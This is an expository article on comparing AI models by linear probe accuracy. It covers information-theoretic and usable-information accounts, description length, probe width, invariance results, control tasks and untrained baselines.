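# Comparing AI models by linear probe accuracy: what the differences measure

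## What a linear probe is and how it is used to rank models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input, such as whether a statement is true, from a neural network's internal activations. They keep the network's weights fixed while they train the probe. The method needs only activations from the network, so it works on almost any model. Researchers often use it to compare models by training a probe for each one, scoring the probes on the same examples and ranking the models by those scores.

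Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of two language models, A and B, to tell true statements from false ones. On new statements, the probe for A has an accuracy of 0.90 and the probe for B 0.80. This difference may mean that A encodes more information than B about which statements are true, but reaching that conclusion takes several further steps.

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes older word-embedding models, which gave each word the same vector in every sentence. Modern models have many layers, and each layer recomputes the vectors from the layer below using information from other tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a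 hidden state, activation, or representation. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 entries. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 280 hidden states, or about a million numbers, and a person can't tell from reading them whether the sentence was true.

### Building a probe

Probing starts with labelled inputs. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, made over a million of them from a public database of facts. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and replacing "United States Army" with "United States Marine Corps" makes it false.

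The researcher runs every statement through the model and saves one hidden state for each, always from the same layer and the same kind of token. Researchers often use a token at the end, because most current language models process text from left to right and only the end position has access to the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the closing punctuation mark in *The Geometry of Truth*. To choose the layer, they ran a separate experiment in which they swapped hidden states between a true and a false version of a prompt and looked for where the swap changed the model's answer.

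What remains is a table of vectors with a label beside each, and fitting a probe to it is ordinary statistics. The usual method is logistic regression. It gives every entry of the hidden state h a weight and adds up the products:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe then converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex. Training therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so the score should not depend on the starting values.

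A simpler method skips the optimisation. The researcher averages the hidden states of the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones, which gives a direction. A new statement's score is how far along that direction its hidden state lies. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing, and they prefer it because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model encodes truth. If the model encodes another feature, such as topic, along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel out the topic. This helps it classify, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark add a similar tilt to the mass-mean direction by multiplying it by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

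*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) divides probes into those designed to find a direction and those trained only to predict the label. The second group includes the multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that is not a linear probe and can do more of the task by itself than a linear probe can.

Finally, the researcher scores the probe on examples it was not trained on. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80 per cent of a dataset and test on the rest, or on other datasets. Wu and Wei split their true and false statements by relation, so the test contains kinds of fact that were absent from training.

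Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on a cut-off, normally a probability of 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 0.67. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the probe ranks eight of these pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.89. Because the two measures can differ this much for the same probe and data, comparing one model's accuracy with another's AUROC would be a mistake.

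### From comparing layers to comparing models

Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers by training linear classifiers, which they called probes, at different layers of a single network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no reversals. The comparison with thermometers is helpful but imperfect, because a probe learns new weights at each layer while a thermometer stays the same from place to place. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that their probes have trainable parts.

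Language researchers had the idea at about the same time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies of word embeddings. Researchers soon went from comparing layers to comparing models. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, presented their method as suitable for any encoder, meaning a model that turns sentences into vectors. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, then built a benchmark of ten probing tasks to compare encoders. They compared three encoder designs, trained in several ways.

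One of Conneau and colleagues' tasks was to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An encoder trained to translate English into German scored 90.9 per cent, while the same design trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 80.7. Conneau and colleagues concluded from gaps like this that translation makes encoders "more linguistically aware". Their main results come from a small non-linear probe, but the reasoning is the same as concluding from accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 that model A knows more. A year later Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, applied one suite of tasks to four language models, and by 2026 Wu and Wei had fitted probes to 20 models from five families.

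Each model needs its own probe. Hidden states in models A and B may differ in length, and even when they don't, the seventeenth entry in A does not correspond to the seventeenth entry in B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe loses accuracy even when researchers move it between two training checkpoints of the same model. The ranking therefore compares pairs of a model and its probe, rather than two models measured with the same probe.

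Researchers have to settle several things for each pair:

- **Layer.** The usual practice is to try several layers and report the best. The alternative is an average over layers, and the two can disagree. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), a study of how well probes can grade the proficiency of language learners, larger models generally did better by their best probe, but on the average over layers a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model came out ahead of the 8-billion one. One type of probe that did badly on the larger model seems to account for the reversal.
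- **Token.** Marks and Tegmark read the statement's closing punctuation. The linear probe of Wu and Wei reads the last token of the whole prompt, which for Qwen2.5 is a line break after the statement has ended.
- **Width.** A probe has one weight per entry of the hidden state, so a wider model gets a larger probe.
- **Label budget.** This is the number of labelled examples for training, from 32 to a million in Wu and Wei's experiments.
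- **Prompt template.** Marks and Tegmark feed the model the bare statement. Wu and Wei wrap it in a chat format, as if a user had typed it.

The type of probe and the size of the penalty on its weights belong on the list too. Wu and Wei try eight penalties and choose one separately for each training run.

### What it takes to get from 0.90 and 0.80 to "A knows more"

The inference looks like a single step because each of its parts is easy to grant without noticing. Spelled out, it needs at least the following:

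1. The gap would survive a new set of test statements and a new random split.
2. The two probes had an equal chance: the same labels, and a layer, token and prompt that suit B as well as they suit A.
3. The probes respond to truth, and not to something that happens to accompany truth in these statements.
4. A's advantage comes from A's own processing, and not from the wording of the statements or from what the probe learned by itself.
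5. A higher score for a weighted sum means that A holds more information about truth, and not the same information in a handier arrangement.
6. A draws on that information when it produces its output.
7. What holds for these statements holds for others.

The first condition is the easiest to check, and it is the only one that depends on sample size. With 1,000 test statements, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.10 is far too large to be due to chance.

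Conneau and colleagues found an example of the third. One of their tasks was to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb, which was also the majority tense in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences. A plain average of word vectors, which has no information about word order or about which verb is the main one, scored 89.1 per cent. The study's encoder trained on English-German translation scored 90.5 per cent. A probe could therefore score high on this task by detecting only the majority tense of the sentence.

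### Present, decodable, used, expressed

Much of the confusion about probes comes from running together four different claims about a piece of information.

Information about a property is *present* in a hidden state if the hidden state reduces uncertainty about that property at all, even if extracting the information takes an elaborate method. This is a weak claim, because information can be present but hard to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code for the same picture. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person in danger from the lion. They also note that a layer can never add information about the input to what the layer below it had. Linear probes still do better at deeper layers because the information there is better arranged for them to read.

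Information is *decodable* by a given kind of probe if a probe of that kind can recover it. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder to reproduce its input sentence, which requires it to retain the words. Yet a probe trained to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained was right only 17.5 per cent of the time. They suggest that the encoder stored the words in a complex form that their probe could not easily extract. The scores of 0.90 and 0.80 in the example measure only decodability by a linear probe.

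Information is *used* if it affects the model's output, which researchers show by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can still read this information. A model may also use information stored in a form that no linear probe can read.

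Information is *expressed* if a person can get it from the model's answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) measures both decodability and expression. The experimenters inject one of nine sentences into a model's internal activity. A probe then uses a hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict which sentence was injected, and the model gives its own answer, a number from 1 to 9, at that token. Decodability and expression can differ widely. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that probes scored 84 per cent on rare facts in the OLMo 2 models, while the models' answers scored 54 per cent.

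### Three readings of the gap

Researchers who agree on the numbers still disagree about what a difference such as that between A and B measures.

On one view, a difference in probe accuracy reflects a difference in what the models represent. A weighted sum is too simple to work out whether Chicago is in Canada, so if a linear probe classifies such statements correctly, the model must already have done the necessary computation. If the probe is correct more often on model A than on model B, then A must have done more of that computation. Marks and Tegmark come close to this view. They found that truth probes generalised better to new topics in the larger LLaMA-2 models, and took this as a sign that larger models linearly represent more general concepts, including truth. They expected larger models to be better at labelling statements, but write that it is not obvious that probes on them should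 generalise better. Their evidence also includes interventions on the models. Ye and colleagues use stronger language. When a model has seen a fact in training but answers wrongly, they count a strong internal signal, such as a high probe score, as "latent knowledge".

Others hold that the gap in accuracy tracks how easily one kind of probe can extract something. Alain and Bengio say that their probes only measure linear separability. Wu and Wei call their quantity "how readable a behaviour is", which is all they need to monitor models for harmful content. If a probe makes fewer errors on one model than on another, the first is easier to monitor, regardless of what information either contains. Belinkov's view is close to this position. He complains that the literature uses words like "quality" and "readability" without defining them. To him, absolute claims about the quality of a representation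 seem difficult to make, but with better controls researchers can make relative claims about how extractable a property is.

The third group attributes knowledge to a model only if the model uses the information that the probe reads. Barez and colleagues accept probing as a way to show that information is present and to suggest hypotheses for causal tests. They reject it as evidence that a model relies on the information, which limits what can be claimed about A. They also reject inferring from a low score that a property is absent, so B's lower score does not show that B lacks it. Their list of appropriate uses includes comparisons between layers but not between models.

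The extraction view needs the fewest assumptions, and something like it follows from the procedure itself if both probes had an equal chance. The other two views add premises that can be tested. Suppose a more flexible probe raises B's score from 0.80 to 0.90, and the probe could not have scored well by learning the task itself. Anyone who takes the score to show what a model represents would have to accept that B represented truth all along, though not linearly. The extraction view already allows for this result. Or suppose someone erases everything the probe can read in A, and A's answers about true and false statements don't change. A's information would still be easier to read than B's, but the result would cast doubt on the claim that A knows more, although a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network could also explain it.

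## What theory says about comparing probe scores

The hidden states of A and B almost certainly hold the same amount of information, in the information-theoretic sense, about which statements are true, even though A's probe scores 0.90 and B's scores 0.80. Much of the theory of probing is an attempt to work out what the scores compare instead.

### Why total information cannot rank models

Information theory measures uncertainty about a label T by its entropy, H(T). This is one bit for a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The mutual information between the label and a hidden state R is the amount by which knowing R reduces that uncertainty:

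I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Alain and Bengio's point that a layer can never add information is a case of the data-processing inequality. If a network computes a representation R from a sentence S and nothing else, then R contains no more information about any label T than S does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Mutual information assumes an ideal predictor that already has the true probability of every label given every sentence. Such a predictor needs only the words "Chicago is in Canada" to determine whether the statement is true. A model does add knowledge that it learned in training and stores in its weights, but no network could improve on the ideal predictor's answer.

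Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, complete the argument by assuming that no two sentences produce the same hidden state. This assumption is mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers, so a coincidence has probability zero. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the hidden state. Recovery is itself a kind of processing, so the inequality also applies in the other direction, I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities must be equal. The paper states the result for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but it holds for any network that gives different sentences different hidden states, including one with random weights.

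A, B and the raw text all tie on this measure. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn only about language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the model. They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's average log loss is never lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

The proof ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic and assumes a perfect probe, which would need unlimited data. The need for unlimited data matters a great deal in practice, as experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show. They trained deep probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's hidden states or fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's hidden state determines the word, so in theory BERT can't do worse than fastText. Yet in Basque the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty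 with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) redefines mutual information to allow for finite data and for probes that don't match the true distribution. This version does not obey the data-processing inequality.

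### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", and mentioned one recent paper as a possible exception to their claim that nobody had attempted one. In that paper, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal predictor with a limited one. They first fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. Usable information is the difference:

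I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, a linear probe scored by log loss estimates it.

Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted and plain texts carry the same mutual information about any label, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. But a reader who can't break the code learns a lot from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted one. Decryption adds no information in the classical sense, but it does a computation that the reader could not. A network's layers can likewise transform the input so that a linear probe can use information it couldn't extract before.

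Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, observed this in a speech model with 24 layers. When they used linear probes to identify spoken words, the estimated information peaked in the middle layers. The estimates rose when they included all the later layers in the probe and retrained those too, which suggests that the information was already there in a non-linear form.

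A small example shows the difference between total and usable information. Two bits, a and b, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One model stores (a, b), and a second model stores (a, b, a XOR b). Either set of entries determines the label, so both models hold the full one bit of information about it.

A linear probe on the three-entry model can get all four cases right by reading the last entry. On the two-entry model, the best linear threshold gets three right. For instance, predicting 1 whenever a + b is above 0.5 fails only when both bits are 1. To get all four right, the sum w₁a + w₂b + c would have to be positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the two values that must be positive add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the two that must be negative, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and c works.

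Logistic regression does even worse on the two-entry model. Because the four cases are symmetrical, its log loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which gives every case a probability of 0.5. The two-entry model's usable information for linear probes is therefore zero bits, compared with one bit for the three-entry model.

The gap disappears if the probe can multiply entries, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a representation that encodes a property in a highly non-linear form may have high total information about it but low usable information. A ranking by usable information is always relative to a family of probes, so a different family can give a different ranking.

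The three-entry model's higher score does reflect computation that the two-entry model has not done. But a probe can score perfectly on a model that never computed XOR. Suppose the third entry were a AND b instead. Then a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), which is a weighted sum of the entries, so the probe again gets four out of four. A perfect score shows only that the model has computed enough for a weighted sum to give XOR. The two-entry model's low score also doesn't show that it can't compute XOR, because it might do so in its next layer.

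Accuracy and usable information can also rank models differently when the family of probes stays the same. Suppose half the statements are true, and the probe for model A always gives a probability of 0.9 to its chosen answer and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its average loss is 0.47 bits, so it extracts 0.53 of the 1 bit available. The probe for model B is right and almost certain on 60 per cent of the statements, and guesses on the other 40 per cent. Its accuracy is only 0.80, but its average loss is 0.40 bits, so it extracts 0.60 bits, more than the probe for model A. Choi and colleagues prove that accuracy constrains the information estimate only loosely, although they think it is often a good stand-in in practice. Researchers who make claims about information should therefore report log loss as well.

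### Scoring the effort of extraction

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, not on how hard that probe is to find. Two models could tie even if one model's probe needs 100 labeled examples and the other's needs 100,000. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes that difficulty in the score.

Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has a set of hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a trained probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The total is the probe's log loss. But Bob does not have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. Voita and Titov account for these extra bits in two ways.

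In the *variational code*, Alice sends the weights. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution over weights, and she pays for the divergence between that prior and the distribution she ends up with. Weights that need little precision are cheap. The *online code* avoids sending weights at all. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have gone through:

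L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 true-or-false labels and the probes for both models eventually reach a loss of 0.3 bits per label. If the probe for A reaches that level after 100 labels and is useless before then, with a loss of 1 bit per label, its total is 100 + 900 × 0.3 = 370 bits. If the probe for B needs 500 labels, its total is 500 + 500 × 0.3 = 650 bits. The final probes are equally good, but their description lengths differ by 280 bits. In effect, the online code summarises in one number how probe quality changes with the number of labels.

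Voita and Titov tested the method with non-linear probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model older than BERT. Which of its two upper layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed. With one seed, the first layer scored 97.48 per cent and the second 97.31; with another, they scored 97.38 and 97.48. The description lengths differed clearly over all five seeds, at around 96 and 115 kilobits for the online code. On the word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for randomly assigned labels (a control task) than for real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to send. When accuracy is this unstable between layers of a single model, there is little reason to trust a difference of a tenth of a point between two models.

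Description length is partly arbitrary too. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that it depends on the prior, and that one can always pick a prior that favours certain probes. The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, but its result still depends on how the probe learns.

*Pareto Probing* trains many probes of different complexity on each kind of representation and plots accuracy against complexity, rather than settling on a single trade-off between the two. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form the Pareto frontier. The paper measures complexity in several ways, including the nuclear norm of the probe's weights (the sum of the weight matrix's singular values) and the probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels. If one model's frontier lies above another's everywhere, that model ranks higher however complex a probe the researcher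 allows, but if the frontiers cross, the ranking depends on that choice.

The frontiers of two representations can cross in practice, so which one scores higher can depend on the probe's complexity. When the task was to label parts of speech in English, the best input for simple linear probes was a one-hot code, which identifies the word and contains nothing about its context. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, did better only with more complex probes. The paper calls it nonsensical to infer that a one-hot code holds more linguistic structure than BERT, and attributes the result to the task, because a word's identity largely determines its part of speech.

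They then tried a harder task, working out the full grammatical tree of a sentence, and summarised each frontier by the area under it. In English, BERT and ALBERT both scored 0.57 and RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, scored 0.54, while fastText scored 0.40 and the one-hot code 0.32. The task separates models that use context from those that don't, but it hardly separates the three contextual models. People who rank language models want to make that kind of comparison.

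### Width

The larger probe that a wider model gets has more freedom to fit its training labels. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 says how much more. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that they have no avoidable alignments such as three points on one line in a plane. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. The fraction of these labellings that a linear threshold can separate perfectly is

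2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the same as the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is at most d + 1, there can't be more than d heads, so every labelling is separable.

The XOR example fits the formula. For four points in two dimensions, the fraction of separable labellings equals the chance of at most two heads in three coin tosses, which is 7/8. So 14 of the 16 labellings are separable, and the two exceptions are XOR and its opposite. Adding a third entry that puts the four points in general position makes all 16 separable, which is why a AND b worked as well as the answer itself.

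Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 statements at random. A linear probe can fit the labels perfectly on a model of width 4,096, and also on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which has width 3,584. On a model of width 896, the chance of a perfect fit is the same as the chance of getting at most 896 heads in 1,999 fair coin tosses, where the average is about 1,000. That chance is about two in a million. Training accuracy would therefore rank the wider models above the narrower one, even though the labels have nothing to do with any of them.

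Testing on held-out examples fixes this problem. If the labels are random, what a probe memorises doesn't help it classify new statements, and both models will score around 0.5. The comparisons above that use held-out data therefore avoid this error.

Width can still affect scores in other ways. With few labels, a wide probe has many ways to fit the training data and most of them generalise badly, so the wider model may score lower than it would with more data. The penalty on large weights can reduce this effect, but then the comparison depends on the penalty. With plenty of labels, the wider model may instead have an advantage. A wide layer may contain many non-linear combinations of its inputs, and, as in the smaller case of a AND b, a weighted sum of these may match a property that the model never computed as such. Held-out testing can't detect this, because the probe's rule works on new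 examples.

Testing on held-out data does not remove clues that merely accompany the label, such as the majority tense in Conneau and colleagues' task. A wider hidden state may carry more of these clues in a linear form.

Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advise researchers to compare representations of the same size as far as possible, and to check that a result holds over a range of probe complexities. They worry that smaller representations may reach their best accuracy with simpler probes and so look better than they are. Reducing the wider model's hidden states to 896 dimensions would make the sizes equal, but the researcher would have to choose which dimensions to keep, and that choice can change the score.

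### When two models must get the same score

Rotating, stretching or shearing a model's hidden states doesn't change how well the best linear probe can do. Suppose model B's hidden state is always h′ = Mh + c, where h is model A's hidden state, M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. For any linear probe on A with score w·h + b, the probe on B with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and constant b − w′·c gives every example the same score. The best possible accuracy, AUROC and log loss are therefore the same for both models.

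With common training methods, fewer changes to the hidden states are guaranteed to leave the score unchanged. Under the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, only shifts, rotations and reflections are, provided that the penalty excludes the constant b. If B's hidden states are simply twice as long as A's, the same probe needs weights half as large, so its penalty is a quarter of the size. Tuning the penalty separately for each model can correct an overall difference in scale, but not a stretch along only some directions. Such a stretch can also change a mass-mean probe's score, unless the researcher applies Marks and Tegmark's correction with the inverse covariance. Non-linear changes can raise or lower the score.

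If two models' hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, linear probes should score the same on both. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) ask when the models' outputs guarantee that their hidden states are related this way. They study models, including standard language models, that assign each next token y after a text x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here f(x) is the hidden state at the last token, just before the model converts it into predictions, and g(y) is a vector for each token y in the vocabulary.

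Suppose that two such models have the same vocabulary and give the same next-token probabilities after every possible text. Marconato and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map must then relate the parts of f that affect the predictions, even if the models have different widths. The remaining parts of f can differ in any way. If the widths are equal, and both f and the differences between token vectors span the whole space, the map covers the entire hidden state. In that case, the best unpenalised linear probe at this layer must score the same on both models for any property.

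The "all or none" theorem concerns a narrower kind of probe, which uses the hidden state for a text to predict how the model would answer a question appended to it, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear function of that hidden state gives the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model would give after processing the question. A linear relation between the hidden states before and after the question makes this probe possible. By the theorem, if one model has this relation, and the relation lies within the parts of the hidden state that affect predictions, then every model with the same next-token distribution has it too. The probe recovers the model's own answer, which may differ from the correct label.

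The theorem covers only the last token's hidden state at the very end of the network. Probes often score best on an earlier layer, and two models with identical outputs could have quite different earlier layers. The theorem also requires identical outputs, which two separately trained models will hardly ever have.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that models with close output distributions need not have similar representations, at least when closeness is measured in the usual way, by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average difference between two models' log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probability for each output. They construct pairs of models in which each group of inputs lies close to the vector for its correct label, but the groups are in a different order in each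 model. As they lengthen the label vectors, both models become more confident and the unlikely labels contribute less to the divergence. In one series, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the best-matched directions of the two representations stayed at or below 0.001. Two models can therefore have almost identical outputs, and both be almost perfect at their task, without any linear map between their hidden states.

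Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the same image classifier twice, with two-dimensional hidden states. The test losses were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.18), but images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships in one version and between those of cars and horses in the other. If the groups lie roughly around a circle, a straight line can separate trucks and ships from the rest in the first version but not in the second. A linear probe for "truck or ship" would then score much higher on the first, although neither version is better at recognising trucks or ships. The two versions' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example applies to models that perform equally well, not to models with nearly identical predictions.

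Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, under which models with close outputs must have similar hidden states. It uses the variance of differences in log probability, so unlikely outputs count as well as likely ones. If two models are within ε on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the width of the representations and a difference of 1 means they are entirely dissimilar. For a width of 3,584, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00014. Even their small image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. On an artificial task, networks with wider internal layers learned closer distributions and more similar representations, but the hidden states being compared had only two dimensions.

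## Testing the probe: control tasks, untrained networks and other probe designs

Testing a probe on held-out examples does not reveal whether it has memorised words. Most words in the new sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a memorised rule such as "'dog' is a noun" still works. A probe can therefore score well even if the model's hidden state encodes only the identity of the word and nothing about its part of speech.

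### A task that only memorisation can solve

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can become in this way. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the hidden state for one word in an English sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of the word. "Run" might be tagged as an adjective everywhere, even where it is used as a verb or a noun. They drew these tags at the same frequencies as the real ones, so each tag makes up a similar share of both tasks.

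No network could have learned the control task's tags in its own training. To predict a tag correctly, the probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and recall the word's tag from the probe's training set. If the word did not occur there, the probe can only guess. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3 per cent. On the control task they scored 71.2 and 92.8 per cent, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. The non-linear probe can memorise an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe memorises less, but still a lot, since it gets 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

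The two probes also made different mistakes. The non-linear probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled singular proper names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately and combined them itself.

A smaller probe memorises less. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

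### Three representations and two rankings

Hewitt and Liang then kept the probe the same and changed what it read. They compared ELMo's two upper layers with an untrained network, which had random weights but received ELMo's own trained word vectors as input. The linear probe gave these results, in per cent (the control accuracies follow from the other two columns):

| Representation | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
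|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's first layer has a probe accuracy 0.6 points higher than the second, the same order that several earlier studies had found, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower.

Hewitt and Liang attribute the difference to the probe using word identity as a clue to the part of speech. Words may be easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors. A probe on that layer could then rely more on memorised pairs of words and tags, while a probe on the second layer would have to rely more on information ELMo had computed from the sentence. If so, the 0.6 points reflect how easily words can be identified, not a better representation of parts of speech.

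The same reasoning changes the comparison with the untrained network. The probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate at tagging parts of speech than the probe on the untrained network, but its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower. It had much less opportunity to memorise and still did slightly better, so the small gap doesn't by itself show that training added little information about parts of speech to that layer.

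These figures are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it. Control accuracy measures how well a probe can identify words when nothing else helps, not how much the probe for the real task relied on identifying words. The reversal also doesn't appear in one of Hewitt and Liang's comparisons. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, they used a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The first layer had higher accuracy (89.7 against 84.5) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). With a non-linear probe, the second layer had higher selectivity (1.4 against −1.0).

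The argument also applies to comparisons between models. A probe may identify words more easily in one model than in another because of differences in width, depth or how the models split text into tokens. Suppose that some names occur mostly in true statements, and that model A's hidden states at the final full stop retain more information about those names than model B's. A probe could then score 0.90 on A and 0.80 on B by memorising names, even if A encodes no more than B about which statements are true.

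### Untrained networks and the label budget

Researchers can also test a probe without random labels by training it on an untrained baseline, a network of the same design with random weights. The probe's accuracy on that network can't come from anything the network learned.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used an untrained network as a baseline for comparing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained LSTMs of similar design on four objectives, including translation, predicting the next word and reproducing the input. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. With probes trained on all the labelled sentences, the best trained network scored 97.0 per cent on part-of-speech tagging, and the untrained one scored 93.8. Giving each word its most frequent tag, regardless of context,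 scored 89.9.

When they trained the probes on 1 per cent of the labelled sentences, the best trained network still scored 94.8. The untrained network's best score fell to 79.5, which came from its plain word vectors. Its first recurrent layer, which had produced the earlier 93.8, fell to 74.5, below the 81.8 that the most-frequent-tag rule still achieved.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that random layers mix each word with its neighbours but leave the neighbours recoverable. Given enough labels, a probe can then memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, and probes on the untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. The trained networks were still better for tagging, so that advantage must come from something other than preserving information about neighbouring words.

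The size of that advantage, however, depends on the number of labels. The best trained network leads the untrained one by 3.2 points with all the labels and by 15.3 with 1 per cent of them. The order can also change. On the first recurrent layer, a network trained on 15 million sentences to reproduce its input scored 93.1 with all the labels, below the untrained network's 93.8. With 1 per cent, the trained network scored 82.3 and the untrained one 74.5. From the first result alone, this training would appear to have made the network worse for tagging. Voita and Titov's description length partly avoids the problem because it takes the number of labels into account.

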